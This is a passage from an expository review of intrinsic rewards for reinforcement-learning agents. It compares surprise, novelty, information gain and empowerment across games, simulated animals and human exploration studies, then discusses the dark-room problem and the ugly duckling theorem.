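Hugessen and colleagues wanted a single agent that would do well in both kinds of world. Before each episode, their adaptive agent chooses whether to maximise or minimise surprise. It makes the choice with a *bandit* algorithm, which tries each option repeatedly and increasingly favours the one with the better results. The result it tracks is

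f = |H − H_rand| / H_rand

where H is the entropy of the states the agent visited in the episode and H_rand is the average for an agent that acts at random. A random agent can't respond to what it sees, so Hugessen and colleagues take a large difference as evidence that the trained agent is controlling the entropy.

The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in *Tetris*, where it regularly survived to the 200-step limit. On the large butterfly map, it chose to minimise surprise and caught more than half the butterflies.

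The researchers also tested the agents on existing games, including MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In MinAtar's *Freeway*, where the player crosses a busy road, and in *Breakout*, the adaptive agent scored about as well as an agent trained on points. But in *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, an agent trained on points had about the same entropy as a random one, so pushing entropy up or down is unlikely to help an agent score in these games. In the original Atari *Freeway*, the agent trained on points did best, followed by the adaptive agent and then the maximiser, while the minimiser scored nothing.

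The agent chooses the sign in this method, but the designer still influences the choice. Suppose an agent can lower the entropy to 20 bits or raise it to 100. If a random agent's entropy is 80, minimising changes it by 60 and maximising by only 20, so the adaptive agent will minimise. If the random agent's entropy is 40, the adaptive agent will maximise. It chooses whichever extreme is farther from the random agent's entropy, so the choice depends on whether that entropy is above or below the midpoint. The sum in the *SMiRL* table is nearly the same comparison, with RND in place of the surprise-maximiser.

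This rule can produce the opposite of what a designer wants. On the small butterfly map, even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, which leaves less entropy to remove. Minimising and maximising then change the entropy by about the same amount. The adaptive agent ended up maximising entropy by avoiding butterflies.

In a further test, Hugessen and colleagues changed only the number of butterflies on the large map, keeping the reward formula, the features and the movement rules the same. When butterflies were very common, the adaptive agent avoided them. At medium densities it switched back and forth, and when they were very rare it caught almost all of them.

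The agent's preferred outcome reversed, which matters because the test for a hidden goal concerns outcomes in the world. To predict which outcome the agent will prefer, a designer has to know how many butterflies a random agent would catch. One could still reasonably say that the agent's goal never changed, because it always tried to move the entropy as far as possible from the random level. It caught or spared butterflies as a means to that end, much as a points-collecting agent takes a different route in a different maze. On this description, the method has replaced a preference for order or disorder with a preference for control.

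The random agent's behavior also depends on design choices. If a designer added several "do nothing" actions to the small map, a trained agent could still do everything it could before, but the random agent would move less and catch fewer butterflies, which would probably raise its entropy. That could be enough to make the adaptive agent catch butterflies instead of avoiding them.

The probability model also affects what counts as disorder. It treats cells as independent, so it can't represent correlations between them. For example, if 100 lamps all switch on and off together and are on half the time, this model assigns them 100 bits of entropy. A model of the whole panel would assign them one bit, since the panel has only two patterns. With the independent model, an agent that minimises surprise has a strong reason to get away from the lamps.

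For the original *Freeway*, the researchers used a bell curve for each pixel, so H became a differential entropy, and changing the units of brightness would add the same amount to H and H_rand. This would change the denominator of f but not its numerator, which affects how long the bandit keeps trying both options.

### How the ranking changes with the map

In *Merits of Curiosity* (*Open Mind*, 2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues tested a wider range of environments than butterflies and mazes, which are extreme cases. Their program generates maps of connected states, with corridors and rooms, and gives each room a special property. A *sink* room is easy to enter from elsewhere, a *source* room has many one-way exits to distant places, and in a *stochastic* room the agent's actions lead to random neighbouring states.

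The main maps had 100 states, including four rooms of 16 states each. The agents started without knowing how the states were connected and built a model as they moved. The study compared six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, which rewards visits to states the agent has seldom visited, surprise about transitions, and information gain.

Gruaz and colleagues judged the agents on three possible aims of exploration: discovering every state, learning an accurate model and visiting all states equally often. Novelty was best for equal visits, while surprise and information gain were generally best for learning an accurate model. For discovering states, all three rewards did about equally well on maps with only ordinary rooms. On maps with a sink, novelty did best, because the other two rewards encourage an agent to try every action, and many of those actions lead back to the sink.

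Another test changed only how much the paths branched. The map had one small sink and 96 other states. When those states formed a single line, the novelty-seeking agent was among the best at discovering states and learning the model. When they formed a tree, it was among the worst, because it sometimes chose a known route to a rarely visited state over an action it had never tried, and so missed whole branches. Gruaz and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, which found that novelty was the main drive behind human exploration, used a map much like the single line. They recommend repeating it with a branching map.

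On maps with one room of each kind, a surprise-seeking agent eventually spent much of its time in the stochastic room, while a novelty-seeking agent spread its visits almost evenly. With a perfect model of the map, an agent rewarded for empowerment spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options. An agent that still had to learn the map mostly stayed in the sink room, because it treated unfamiliar actions as unpredictable and therefore as offering little control.

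The study also contains evidence that a single reward could work in almost any environment. An agent rewarded for a fixed mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best performance on all three aims across 135 further types of map. It also did well when the researchers hid a prize on the map, whether the prize was there from the start or appeared later.

This is an advantage, but the researchers had already settled several questions that a robot with a camera would face. They gave every agent a correct list of states and a perfect memory. The aims were all forms of exploration, and no state was dangerous.

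Adding danger changes the results. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) used a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that ends the episode. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slid into the lava while learning how the ice behaved. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for both made more discoveries per death.

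In a further experiment, agents learned their own features from images in four kinds of environment, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. The agents explored with only an intrinsic reward, then performed a task in a new environment of the same kind. Novelty and information gain were the best rewards in the predictable environments, and empowerment was the best in the random ones.

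In predictable environments, the empowerment-seeking agent settled in open areas away from obstacles, where it had plenty of options. When obstacles moved at random, it kept roaming to maintain its influence over what happened next. The agent rewarded for information gain fixated on the randomly moving walls, although in theory randomness yields no further reward once the agent has understood it.

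Mantiuk and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating ignorance from randomness in practice. Their formula probably contributed, because it measures how much an observation changes the agent's belief about the current state, not its belief about how the world works. Each toss of a coin the agent knows is fair still changes its belief about which side is up, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for tosses, as it would with a reward for surprise.

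### The same rules behind different pictures

The experiments so far changed what could happen in the environment. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed how a game looked but kept its rules and layout the same. The game has ladders, spikes and an enemy, and the player has to take a key to a door. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

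A curiosity-driven agent could not solve the full game, so it trained on smaller versions, with rewards for both curiosity and reaching the end.

| Version of the game | Average time for people | Average deaths | Effect on the agent in the smaller game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 | – |
| Plain blocks replace objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 | No significant change |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 | No significant change |
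| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 | No significant change |
| Same, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 | About twice as many steps |
| All of these clues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 | Not tested |

People relied heavily on what the pictures meant. In the original version, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. The agent had no such knowledge, and it slowed down only when similar things stopped looking alike. Dubey and colleagues trace this to the convolutional network that processed its images, because the network's design builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

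These results bear on the idea that curious agents score well because game designers guide players forward. A key and a door guide people because people know what they mean. The agent doesn't, so any help it gets from the designers' work has to come from the layout, the rules or simple visual patterns. The evidence is limited because the researchers averaged only the successful runs and could have missed a version of the game that made the agent fail more often. They also measured how quickly the agent finished when there was a reward at the end, which doesn't show what it would have preferred without one.

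Human priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, the researchers placed a princess in plain view and hid rewards in the empty space around her. All 30 players assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### Environments built around animals

Intrinsic rewards may look good in video games partly because people designed the games for people. One way to check this is to use environments designed around something else. Two recent studies put agents in simulated animal bodies and compared their behaviour with that of real animals.

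In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) recreated an experiment on young zebrafish to test artificial agents. A device holds the fish's head still while a moving pattern makes it look as though the fish is drifting backwards. Swimming has no effect, so the fish struggles, gives up for a while and then tries again. Agents trained with four existing rewards, including inverse-dynamics curiosity and RND, didn't reproduce this cycle and ended up either always or never swimming.

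The researchers' own reward did reproduce it. It compares two models of the world, one that the agent is still learning and one that it learned earlier, in water where swimming worked. When the agent keeps still, the two models make similar predictions. When it swims, the old model predicts movement and the new one doesn't. The reward is

r = |ε̂ − ε|

where ε measures the current disagreement between the models and ε̂ is its running average. An agent therefore earns most when it stops doing what it has been doing, and it alternates between swimming and resting.

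The old model reflects a good deal of design, because the agent learned it in an environment with a task reward that the researchers shaped so that the agent would rest after swimming back to its position. They also penalised effort in the later experiment, but did so for every reward they tested, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the cycle. The agent behaves like a fish because it compares two environments that the researchers chose, its present one and a past one.

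In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) tested 20 intrinsic rewards in a simulated fruit fly. The agents trained in arenas with obstacles and smells. The researchers then placed each simulated fly on a ball in darkness, with its head held still, to match recordings from nine real flies.

Nine of the 20 rewards produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. All 20 agents had the same body and training arenas, so the reward clearly affected how they turned. The move to darkness may have affected it too, because an agent that had learned to respond to obstacles or smells would have had nothing left to respond to.

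DIAYN matched the real flies best overall. Some flies mostly turn left and others mostly turn right, and DIAYN's skills varied in a similar way. The agent's internal activity predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 82% accuracy. For the real flies, activity in one brain region gave 67% accuracy. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that differences between individual flies may help the population explore more widely.

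But the study used only one design for the body and the arenas, so it can't show whether DIAYN would still do better with a different design. The researchers also gave every agent the same seven actions: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop and groom. They acknowledge that this mostly limits the agents to walking on a flat surface.

The list of actions also affects the random-action term in DIAYN's reward. Four of the seven actions are turns, so a skill that chose evenly among all seven would turn 57% of the time. If the designers had provided only one left turn and one right turn, the same skill would turn 40% of the time.

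## Comparisons of intrinsic rewards with game scores and human play

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained an agent on an intrinsic reward and then observed its behavior. This shows what happens when an agent pursues a reward hard, but the result also depends on how well the agent learned, and each new reward requires another training run. It takes fewer resources to record many players once and then calculate how much of each reward every player would have earned. This method can also include human players and rewards that no agent could feasibly be trained on.

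The drawback is that recordings cover only what those players did. Suppose a maze contains a television, and none of the recorded players found its remote control. The players who saw the most varied pictures would then mostly be those who walked farthest, so variety would correlate with reaching the goal. But an agent trained to maximise variety might find the remote control and keep changing channels instead of reaching the goal.

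### Seven agents in four games

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded seven agents. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one trained on the game's score. The other four used RND or inverse-dynamics curiosity, each with and without the game's score. Every agent played *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge* for 100 million frames per game. The five agents without inverse-dynamics curiosity also spent 12 million frames on a *Minecraft* task where the player collects wood. This gave 26 agent-game pairs and about 2.1 billion time steps.

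For each pair, the researchers calculated three intrinsic objectives over the whole recording. Input entropy is state entropy with each distinct image counted as a state. Information gain is how much the recording reveals about which image follows each image and action. Empowerment is how much information the agent's actions carried about the next image. This measures the control that the agent used, whereas the usual definition measures the most control it could have used.

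They then compared these values with the agents' scores and with a measure of similarity to human players. The human recordings contained about 250,000 frames for each Atari game and 460,000 for *Minecraft*. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with score |
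|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Game score had a correlation of 0.67 with similarity to human play, and entropy and information gain seemed to predict that similarity better. Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for building agents that behave like human players.

### The same encoding on both sides

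To make the calculations feasible, the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels and gave each pixel one of four brightness levels. Two images counted as the same if all 64 pixels matched. Human similarity was the number of these reduced images that both the agent and the people saw, divided by the number that either saw. Both an agent's entropy and its similarity to people depended on this encoding.

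This can produce a correlation even if the agent's choices have nothing to do with human behaviour. Suppose a game has 100 possible reduced images, and people saw 50 of them. An agent that visits 10 images at random will share about 5 with people, and about 55 will appear in at least one of the two recordings, so the similarity is 5/55, or 0.09. An agent that visits 80 images at random will share about 40 out of 90, so the similarity is 0.44. If each agent divides its time equally among its images, the entropy is 3.3 bits for the first and 6.3 bits for the second. The second agent scores higher on both measures only because it visited more images.

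The shared encoding doesn't guarantee a correlation, because similarity falls if people never see the additional images. In *Minecraft*, the random agent had the highest entropy, which the researchers attribute to its swinging the camera around, but it wasn't the most similar to people. So the encoding may account for part of the 0.89 correlation, but the study can't show how much.

It is also unclear how much the similarity measure reveals about the way someone plays. In *Seaquest*, the agent trained on the score earned about five times as many points per step as the random agent but was only half as similar to people. The measure compares only the screens players reached. Matusch and colleagues didn't compare actions because the agents had to play with sticky actions and the people didn't.

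With a second measure of similarity, based on how often each image appeared, the correlation with entropy fell from 0.89 to 0.77 and the correlation with the score fell from 0.67 to 0.26. This supports the paper's claim that entropy is the better guide, but the second measure uses the same reduced images as the first.

The correlation between information gain and human similarity depended heavily on the formula used for information gain. A standard calculation, which updates the agent's beliefs every time it observes a transition, gave −0.36. The researchers instead counted each distinct transition once, which gave the 0.79 in the table. They did this because the games are nearly deterministic, so seeing the same transition again teaches the agent little. But counting distinct transitions is also closer to counting distinct images, and this version of information gain had a correlation of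 0.95 with entropy.

Matusch and colleagues didn't tune the image size or the number of brightness levels, and they take this as a sign that the results aren't sensitive to those settings, but showing that would require testing other settings.

### What the do-nothing agents contribute

The agents that did nothing came last or close to last on almost every measure. In *Breakout*, the do-nothing agent saw the same reduced image for the entire recording. Including one such agent can make almost any two measures correlate, because it scores low on both and the other agents score higher.

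The published values are enough to recalculate the correlations for the Atari games without these agents. The first figure in each table cell is the study's own correlation for all seven agents, and the second is a recalculation for the remaining six.

| Game | Entropy and score | Entropy and human similarity | Score and human similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 0.85; 0.85 | 0.96; 0.80 | 0.74; 0.69 |
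| *Seaquest* | 0.28; −0.13 | 0.89; 0.62 | 0.37; 0.07 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.19; −0.12 | 0.83; 0.05 | 0.69; 0.96 |

Entropy is still the better predictor of human similarity in *Breakout* and *Seaquest*, but its correlation almost disappears in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game, the agent most similar to people combined RND with the score, and two agents that ignored the score had higher entropy. Six agents are too few to give a reliable correlation for any one game. Even so, the recommendation to prefer intrinsic objectives looks much weaker when the comparison includes only agents that are playing.

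### Children and adults in *Crafter*

Matusch and colleagues didn't know what instructions the people in those recordings had received, so the players may have been trying to score. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, published in final form in November 2026, avoids this problem. In the study, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played *Crafter* for up to 20 minutes with no visible score and no stated aim.

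The researchers measured progress mainly by achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They recorded how many achievements each player reached, how many different kinds, and how far along the chain of prerequisites those achievements were. They also measured how much of the map each player visited. For comparison, they trained agents on APT's entropy reward, on NovelD (a novelty reward built on RND) and on a reward for the achievements themselves.

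Adults who made more progress also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. For children, this was true of entropy and empowerment but not information gain, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, an early account of the study from 2023, reported a significant correlation between information gain and progress for people, but the 2025 preprint reported none.

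Adults explored further than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure of progress, although the agents had a million steps and the adults took about 2,700 actions on average. But the adults had a lifetime of experience to draw on, and about half had played *Minecraft*, which *Crafter* resembles. The NovelD agents did about as well as the children except in covering the map.

More surprisingly, the agents trained on entropy had lower entropy than the other trained agents. This is possible because training and measurement used different encodings. APT rewarded variety in features learned from the agent's whole view, inventory and health. The researchers measured variety in a much shorter description, which covered the object in front of the player, the player's inventory and any gain in health, food, water or energy, but left out movement. An agent could therefore keep finding new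 arrangements of trees without raising its measured entropy. The researchers call this variation meaningless and compare it to the noisy television.

Their encoding is a reasonable guess at what people pay attention to, but it has the shared-encoding problem again, because many achievements change the inventory. Suppose a player has found five kinds of object to stand in front of. Making a pickaxe adds five new states, one for each object while the player holds the pickaxe. If the player divides their time equally among all ten states, entropy is one bit higher than before. Progress therefore raises entropy whether or not the player cares about variety. Empowerment has a similar problem, because the researchers summed it over all the states a player had explored.

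Time spent playing could also explain some of the correlation. Entropy and empowerment both rose throughout play, and some children stopped early. The linear fits between each objective and each measure of progress can't distinguish a player who seeks control from one who played longer.

What the children said aloud suggests that they may have been pursuing specific goals. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often ("I need meat!") reached more achievements per episode (correlation 0.80). The sample is tiny, and the children most eager to explore may also have been the most likely to announce their plans. But a child looking for meat would visit new places and gain new abilities on the way, without aiming for entropy or empowerment.

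### Other studies of human exploration

Some recent studies make it easier to tell what people seek. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a world of 61 states. Each state was a picture, and participants moved between states by choosing one of three disks. A path of six states led to the goals. A side branch served as a version of the noisy television, leading to 50 states where two of the three disks moved the participant at random.

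Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the path almost always led to the same one. People who found the 4-franc goal had no financial reason to keep exploring, but some still spent time in the random region. Those who found the 2-franc goal explored much more, and their searches were no shorter in the last episode than in the second.

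An ideal agent seeking information gain would have stopped seeking out the random region. A model that combined novelty with hope for a better prize reproduced the main patterns. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain the participants' behaviour, since 30 of the 57 included in the analysis could afterwards draw the whole route from the traps to the state just before the goal. But Gruaz and colleagues warn that unbranched maps can favour novelty over other rewards, which may apply here too because the path to the goals hardly branched.

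In *Little Alchemy 2*, players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) analysed data from 29,493 players and found that people favoured elements they had rarely used and elements with high empowerment, meaning those that lead to many others. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements, which reflects what the game's makers thought a human could do, while "alien" leads to only one. However, the players' task was to discover new elements, so choosing high-empowerment elements was also a good strategy.

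People's enjoyment doesn't simply rise with novelty or difficulty. *Leveling up fun* (2025) found from player ratings in *Robozzle*, *Trackmania* and *Super Mario Maker* that people preferred levels of medium difficulty. In *Super Mario Maker*, ratings also depended on whether a level was as hard as players expected and whether they completed it. Outside ordinary games, *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that both children and adults pay attention to how controllable and variable things are when they investigate causes.

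People may also adapt their encoding to the task, which a fixed grid of pixels or list of inventory items cannot capture. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) asked 70 people to work out how flasks affected one another's temperature, colour and weight. At each step, participants could choose coarse, medium or fine readings, and finer readings were noisier. Over four tasks, the share of medium readings rose from 35% to 46%, and people who used medium readings more reached slightly more goals. The researchers still decided which three levels of detail to offer.

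### Do games built for people reward novelty?

If game designers guide players by awarding points for finding new things, players who see more should score more. The recordings of Matusch and colleagues clearly support this only in *Breakout*. Staying alive in that game both earns points and changes the picture, so the correlation doesn't require skilful pacing by the designers. The *Minecraft* correlation between entropy and score was even higher, at 0.98, but the four active agents had nearly identical scores, between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step. Most of that correlation must come from the agent that did nothing.

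Agents with higher entropy did not score more in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although its keys, doors and many rooms should make it a good example of designers leading players towards new things. This is weak evidence against the idea, because three of the six active agents scored almost nothing and may never have reached the parts of the game where novelty raises the score.

In the human studies, people sought novelty even when it earned them no money, which gives designers of agents a reason to use it. But Modirshanechi and colleagues placed the novelty away from the money, and participants who sought novelty took longer to get paid. Game designers can just as easily put novelty and rewards in the same place.

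People designed every environment in these comparisons. *Crafter* generates a new map for each episode, but a person decided that wood makes a pickaxe and that a pickaxe is needed for coal. The correlations therefore can't show whether seeking novelty would lead to anything useful in a world that nobody had designed for a player.

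## Why surprise and novelty need a prior description of the world

In every experiment so far, somebody chose the terms for measuring the agent's surprise or novelty, such as grey pixels, joint angles or a list of inventory items. Two arguments, one from a dispute about the brain and the other from logic, suggest that no objective, however good, can avoid that choice.

### The dark-room problem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* holds that living things survive by minimising a quantity called free energy. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so an animal that keeps it low also keeps its surprise low. The animal can do this by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true.

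An obvious objection to the idea that animals minimize surprise is that most of them don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, though such a room is about as predictable as a place can be. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), which debates this puzzle, is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

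Thornton imagines arriving at a football match and finding all the players running around the edge of the pitch. A spectator who decides this is an athletics meeting stops being surprised. But the scene was surprising only because the spectator expected football, and a drive to reduce surprise can't explain where that expectation came from.

Thornton poses a dilemma for the claim that agents reduce surprise. If agents may interpret their sensations with any model, any behaviour will be unsurprising under some model, so the claim is true by definition. If they have no model and just count how often each raw sensation occurs, the claim makes the absurd prediction that agents will go to the least stimulating place they can find and never move again.

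Friston replies that the dark room is low in the wrong quantity. H(s) measures how varied the sensations s are, and in a dark room it is low for everyone. Organisms minimise H(s | m), their average surprise under a model m:

H(s | m) = −E[log p(s | m)]

Average surprise is taken over the sensations the agent actually receives. Suppose a dark room always looks the same, so its entropy H(s) is zero, while a garden shows five scenes equally often, so its entropy is 2.32 bits. One animal's model assigns a probability of 0.05 to darkness and 0.19 to each garden scene. Its average surprise is 4.32 bits in the dark and 2.40 bits in the garden, so it goes outside. Another animal's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to darkness and 0.002 to each garden scene. Its average surprise is about 0.01 bits in the dark and 8.97 bits in the garden, so it stays in. Friston points out that animals like the second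 one exist in caves.

Both animals follow the same rule and choose between the same two places, but their models, m, differ. Friston's reply solves the puzzle by putting the preference in the model instead of the rule. Curiosity also depends on the model. If the animals sought surprise instead, the first would begin in the dark room and the second in the garden.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, make the preference explicit. They define the value of a policy π by how closely its likely outcomes match the outcomes that the agent expects under m:

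−D_KL(P(s_T | π) ‖ P(s_T | m)) = H(P(s_T | π)) + Σ P(s_T | π) ln P(s_T | m)

Here s_T is the final outcome. The last term is an ordinary expected utility, where an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its prior probability. An outcome with a prior of 0.8 therefore has a utility about 2.1 units higher than one with a prior of 0.1. The left-hand side has the same form as entropy measured against a stated reference distribution, which here is m. If m favours no outcome, only the entropy matters, and the agent tries to reach all outcomes equally often. Its behaviour then depends on how somebody divided the world into outcomes.

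Schwartenbeck and colleagues keep these priors fixed, whatever the agent senses. If the agent could revise them, it might come to prefer staying in the dark. Suppose the first animal learns by counting, and its initial expectations count as 20 observations, one of darkness and 3.8 of each garden scene. After three steps shut in the dark, it finds darkness more probable than any one garden scene and prefers to stay. If the same expectations counted as 2,000 observations, the change in preference would take 281 steps. SMiRL agents relearn what is familiar in each episode, so they have no such fixed prior to make them move in a world where nothing happens.

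### Who supplies the model

Friston attributes an organism's model of the world to evolution, development and learning. Part of this model is in the body. Photoreceptors, for example, respond to only some wavelengths, which amounts to an assumption about the light an animal will meet. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, an earlier reply to Thornton, Friston (2010) suggested that natural selection could be seen as optimising the structure of such models.

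Thornton imagines four robots that film football matches and minimise surprise. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot assumes that colours come from light falling on solid objects, so it moves around to sharpen the blob's outline and crashes into a barrier. The second takes its probabilities from the statistics of the image, finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third expects neighbouring pixels to form textures, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth knows about football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

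Friston answers that only one possible model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or the robots' designer would select it. Clark objects that this comparison requires a job for the robots to do and a period over which to average, and that the theory supplies neither. Friston replies that the job is just to keep free energy low over time, because agents that do so last longer.

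This answer works better for animals than for robots. If sensations are discrete, average surprise can't fall below zero, and a robot that expects only darkness reaches that minimum by sitting in a dark cupboard. An animal with the same model would usually starve, but a robot plugged into the wall wouldn't. A designer who wants the robot to film football matches therefore needs a criterion other than surprise to rule out this behavior.

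Engineers do build agents on this theory, using a method called *active inference*, and they write the preferences into the model themselves. *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026) describes agents that have no reward variable. Their goals are in a table of prior probabilities that gives preferred observations higher values. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) explains how to convert a reward R into such a prior:

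p̂(x) ∝ exp(R(x))

The surprise of state x under this prior is −R(x) plus a constant, so a state with more reward is less surprising. The agents usually also seek information, but the goal part of their objective is a reward written as a probability.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that specifying an agent's preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They gave simulated agents different preferences in a nine-square grid, where each agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Some agents had a strong prior preference for being in a particular square at each step. All ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Other agents had preferences only about the final square. They failed more often, but they eventually found all six shortest routes and learned more about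 what their moves did.

### Whether the reply explains anything

A theory that derives behaviour from m might still be a good theory of animals even if m contains the preference, but Sun and Firestone (2020) doubt this in *The Dark Room Problem*. They first argue that hunger would not drive a surprise-minimiser out of the dark room, because hunger is easy to predict and gets steadily worse until the person dies.

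Sun and Firestone accept that Friston's reply can explain why people leave the room, because people who predict that they won't linger there can make the prediction come true by leaving. But they compare it to an argument by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky asked why people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Friston's account could similarly say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone think that self-prediction, like self-reinforcement, is either false or able to explain anything.

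Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that these predictions are optimistic. For example, an animal's body may keep expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, which drives the animal to look for food. They argue that the theory is testable because, once the organism and its niche have set the initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

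Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent that looks far enough ahead will leave the room to gather information, since this lets it predict better later. This gives the agent a reason to move other than a preference for light or food. But information gain also requires a prior, and the reason disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn. Seth and colleagues also describe the free-energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses rather than something to test directly.

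Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, think people would still leave the room even if a drip and a thermostat met all the body's expectations. They also argue that "optimistic" means predicting what one wants, so the reply brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. Pessimistic predictions show how predicting differs from wanting. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to intervene, whereas a mechanism that fulfils predictions should make the person drink more. Sun and Firestone also ask whether looking ahead means over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species.

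Klein, who took part in the same exchange, adds that a theory can fit all the behaviour and still be wrong about how brains produce it.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the dark-room objection in 2024. Lundh (2026), in a review of the 2022 textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that the objection is mistaken. Lundh writes that surprise is always relative to a model, and that human models include a preference for light and a motive to explore, so someone who enters a dark room will turn on the light. But Lundh also quotes the textbook's statement that the model "must also specify the preferred conditions for the agent's existence", and remarks that other theories use the term "value" for this.

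Defenders and critics of free-energy theory agree that surprise has no definite value without a model, which is the point that matters for built agents. They disagree about how much the theory explains once it has a model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018), which is sympathetic to the theory, likewise finds that the minimum of free energy depends on what one assumes about the agent and its task. It notes that a bat might expect to spend a long time in a dark room, while a person doesn't.

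### The ugly duckling theorem

An agent can measure novelty without probabilities, by comparing a new thing with the things it has already seen, but only if some properties count more than others. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every property counts equally, any two different things have the same number of properties in common. He called this the *ugly duckling theorem*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

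The proof counts the properties that two objects share. Given n distinct objects, we can treat each property as the set of objects that have it. Each object is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2^n possible properties. A property shared by two objects must include both, but it can include or leave out each of the other n − 2. Every pair therefore shares exactly 2^(n−2) properties.

Suppose an agent's camera can produce four pictures. A, B and C are views of a grey corridor, and D is a red door. If every set of these pictures counts as a property, there are 16 possible properties. A and B share four of them: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. A and D also share four: {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}.

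If the agent has seen only A and B, then C and D are equally novel, because each shares four properties with A, four with B, and two with both at once. No score based on these counts can rate the red door as more novel than another view of the corridor.

The agent can still recognise an exact repeat, because a picture shares all eight of its properties with itself. Novelty then has only two levels, seen and unseen. That might be enough in a small grid, but a moving camera rarely produces exactly the same picture twice, so almost every picture is unseen and therefore equally novel. Matusch and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the game screens before comparing them.

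Unequal weights break the tie. If the property of being a grey corridor, {A, B, C}, counts ten times and every other property counts once, the similarity of A and B rises to 13 while that of A and D stays at 4, so the door, D, is the novel picture. If {A, D} gets the extra weight, perhaps because sunlight falls on both, A becomes more similar to the door than to the other corridor pictures. A feature map φ sets such weights, because it gives zero weight to any property it can't represent.

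*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. After that date, another green emerald surprises an agent that has been predicting grue, but not one that has been predicting green.

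### Where the weights could come from

The usual reply to Watanabe is that his theorem counts properties nobody would use, such as being either the second view of the corridor or the red door. Quine (1969) also thought it hasty to define similarity by counting shared properties. No learner has to treat all properties equally, so the theorem gives no reason to believe that a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans. But treating properties unequally requires a weighting, which somebody or something has to supply.

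One way to measure novelty is to count changes in a short list of basic features, but the designer must first decide which features are basic. Suppose an agent starts in a room with the light off and the door closed, and records whether the light is on and whether the door is open. Turning on the light and opening the door changes both facts, so the result is the most novel state. Another designer might record whether the light is on and whether exactly one of "light on" and "door open" is true. These two facts contain the same information, but turning on the light and opening the door now changes only the first. Turning on the light and leaving the door closed changes both, so that result is now the most novel state.

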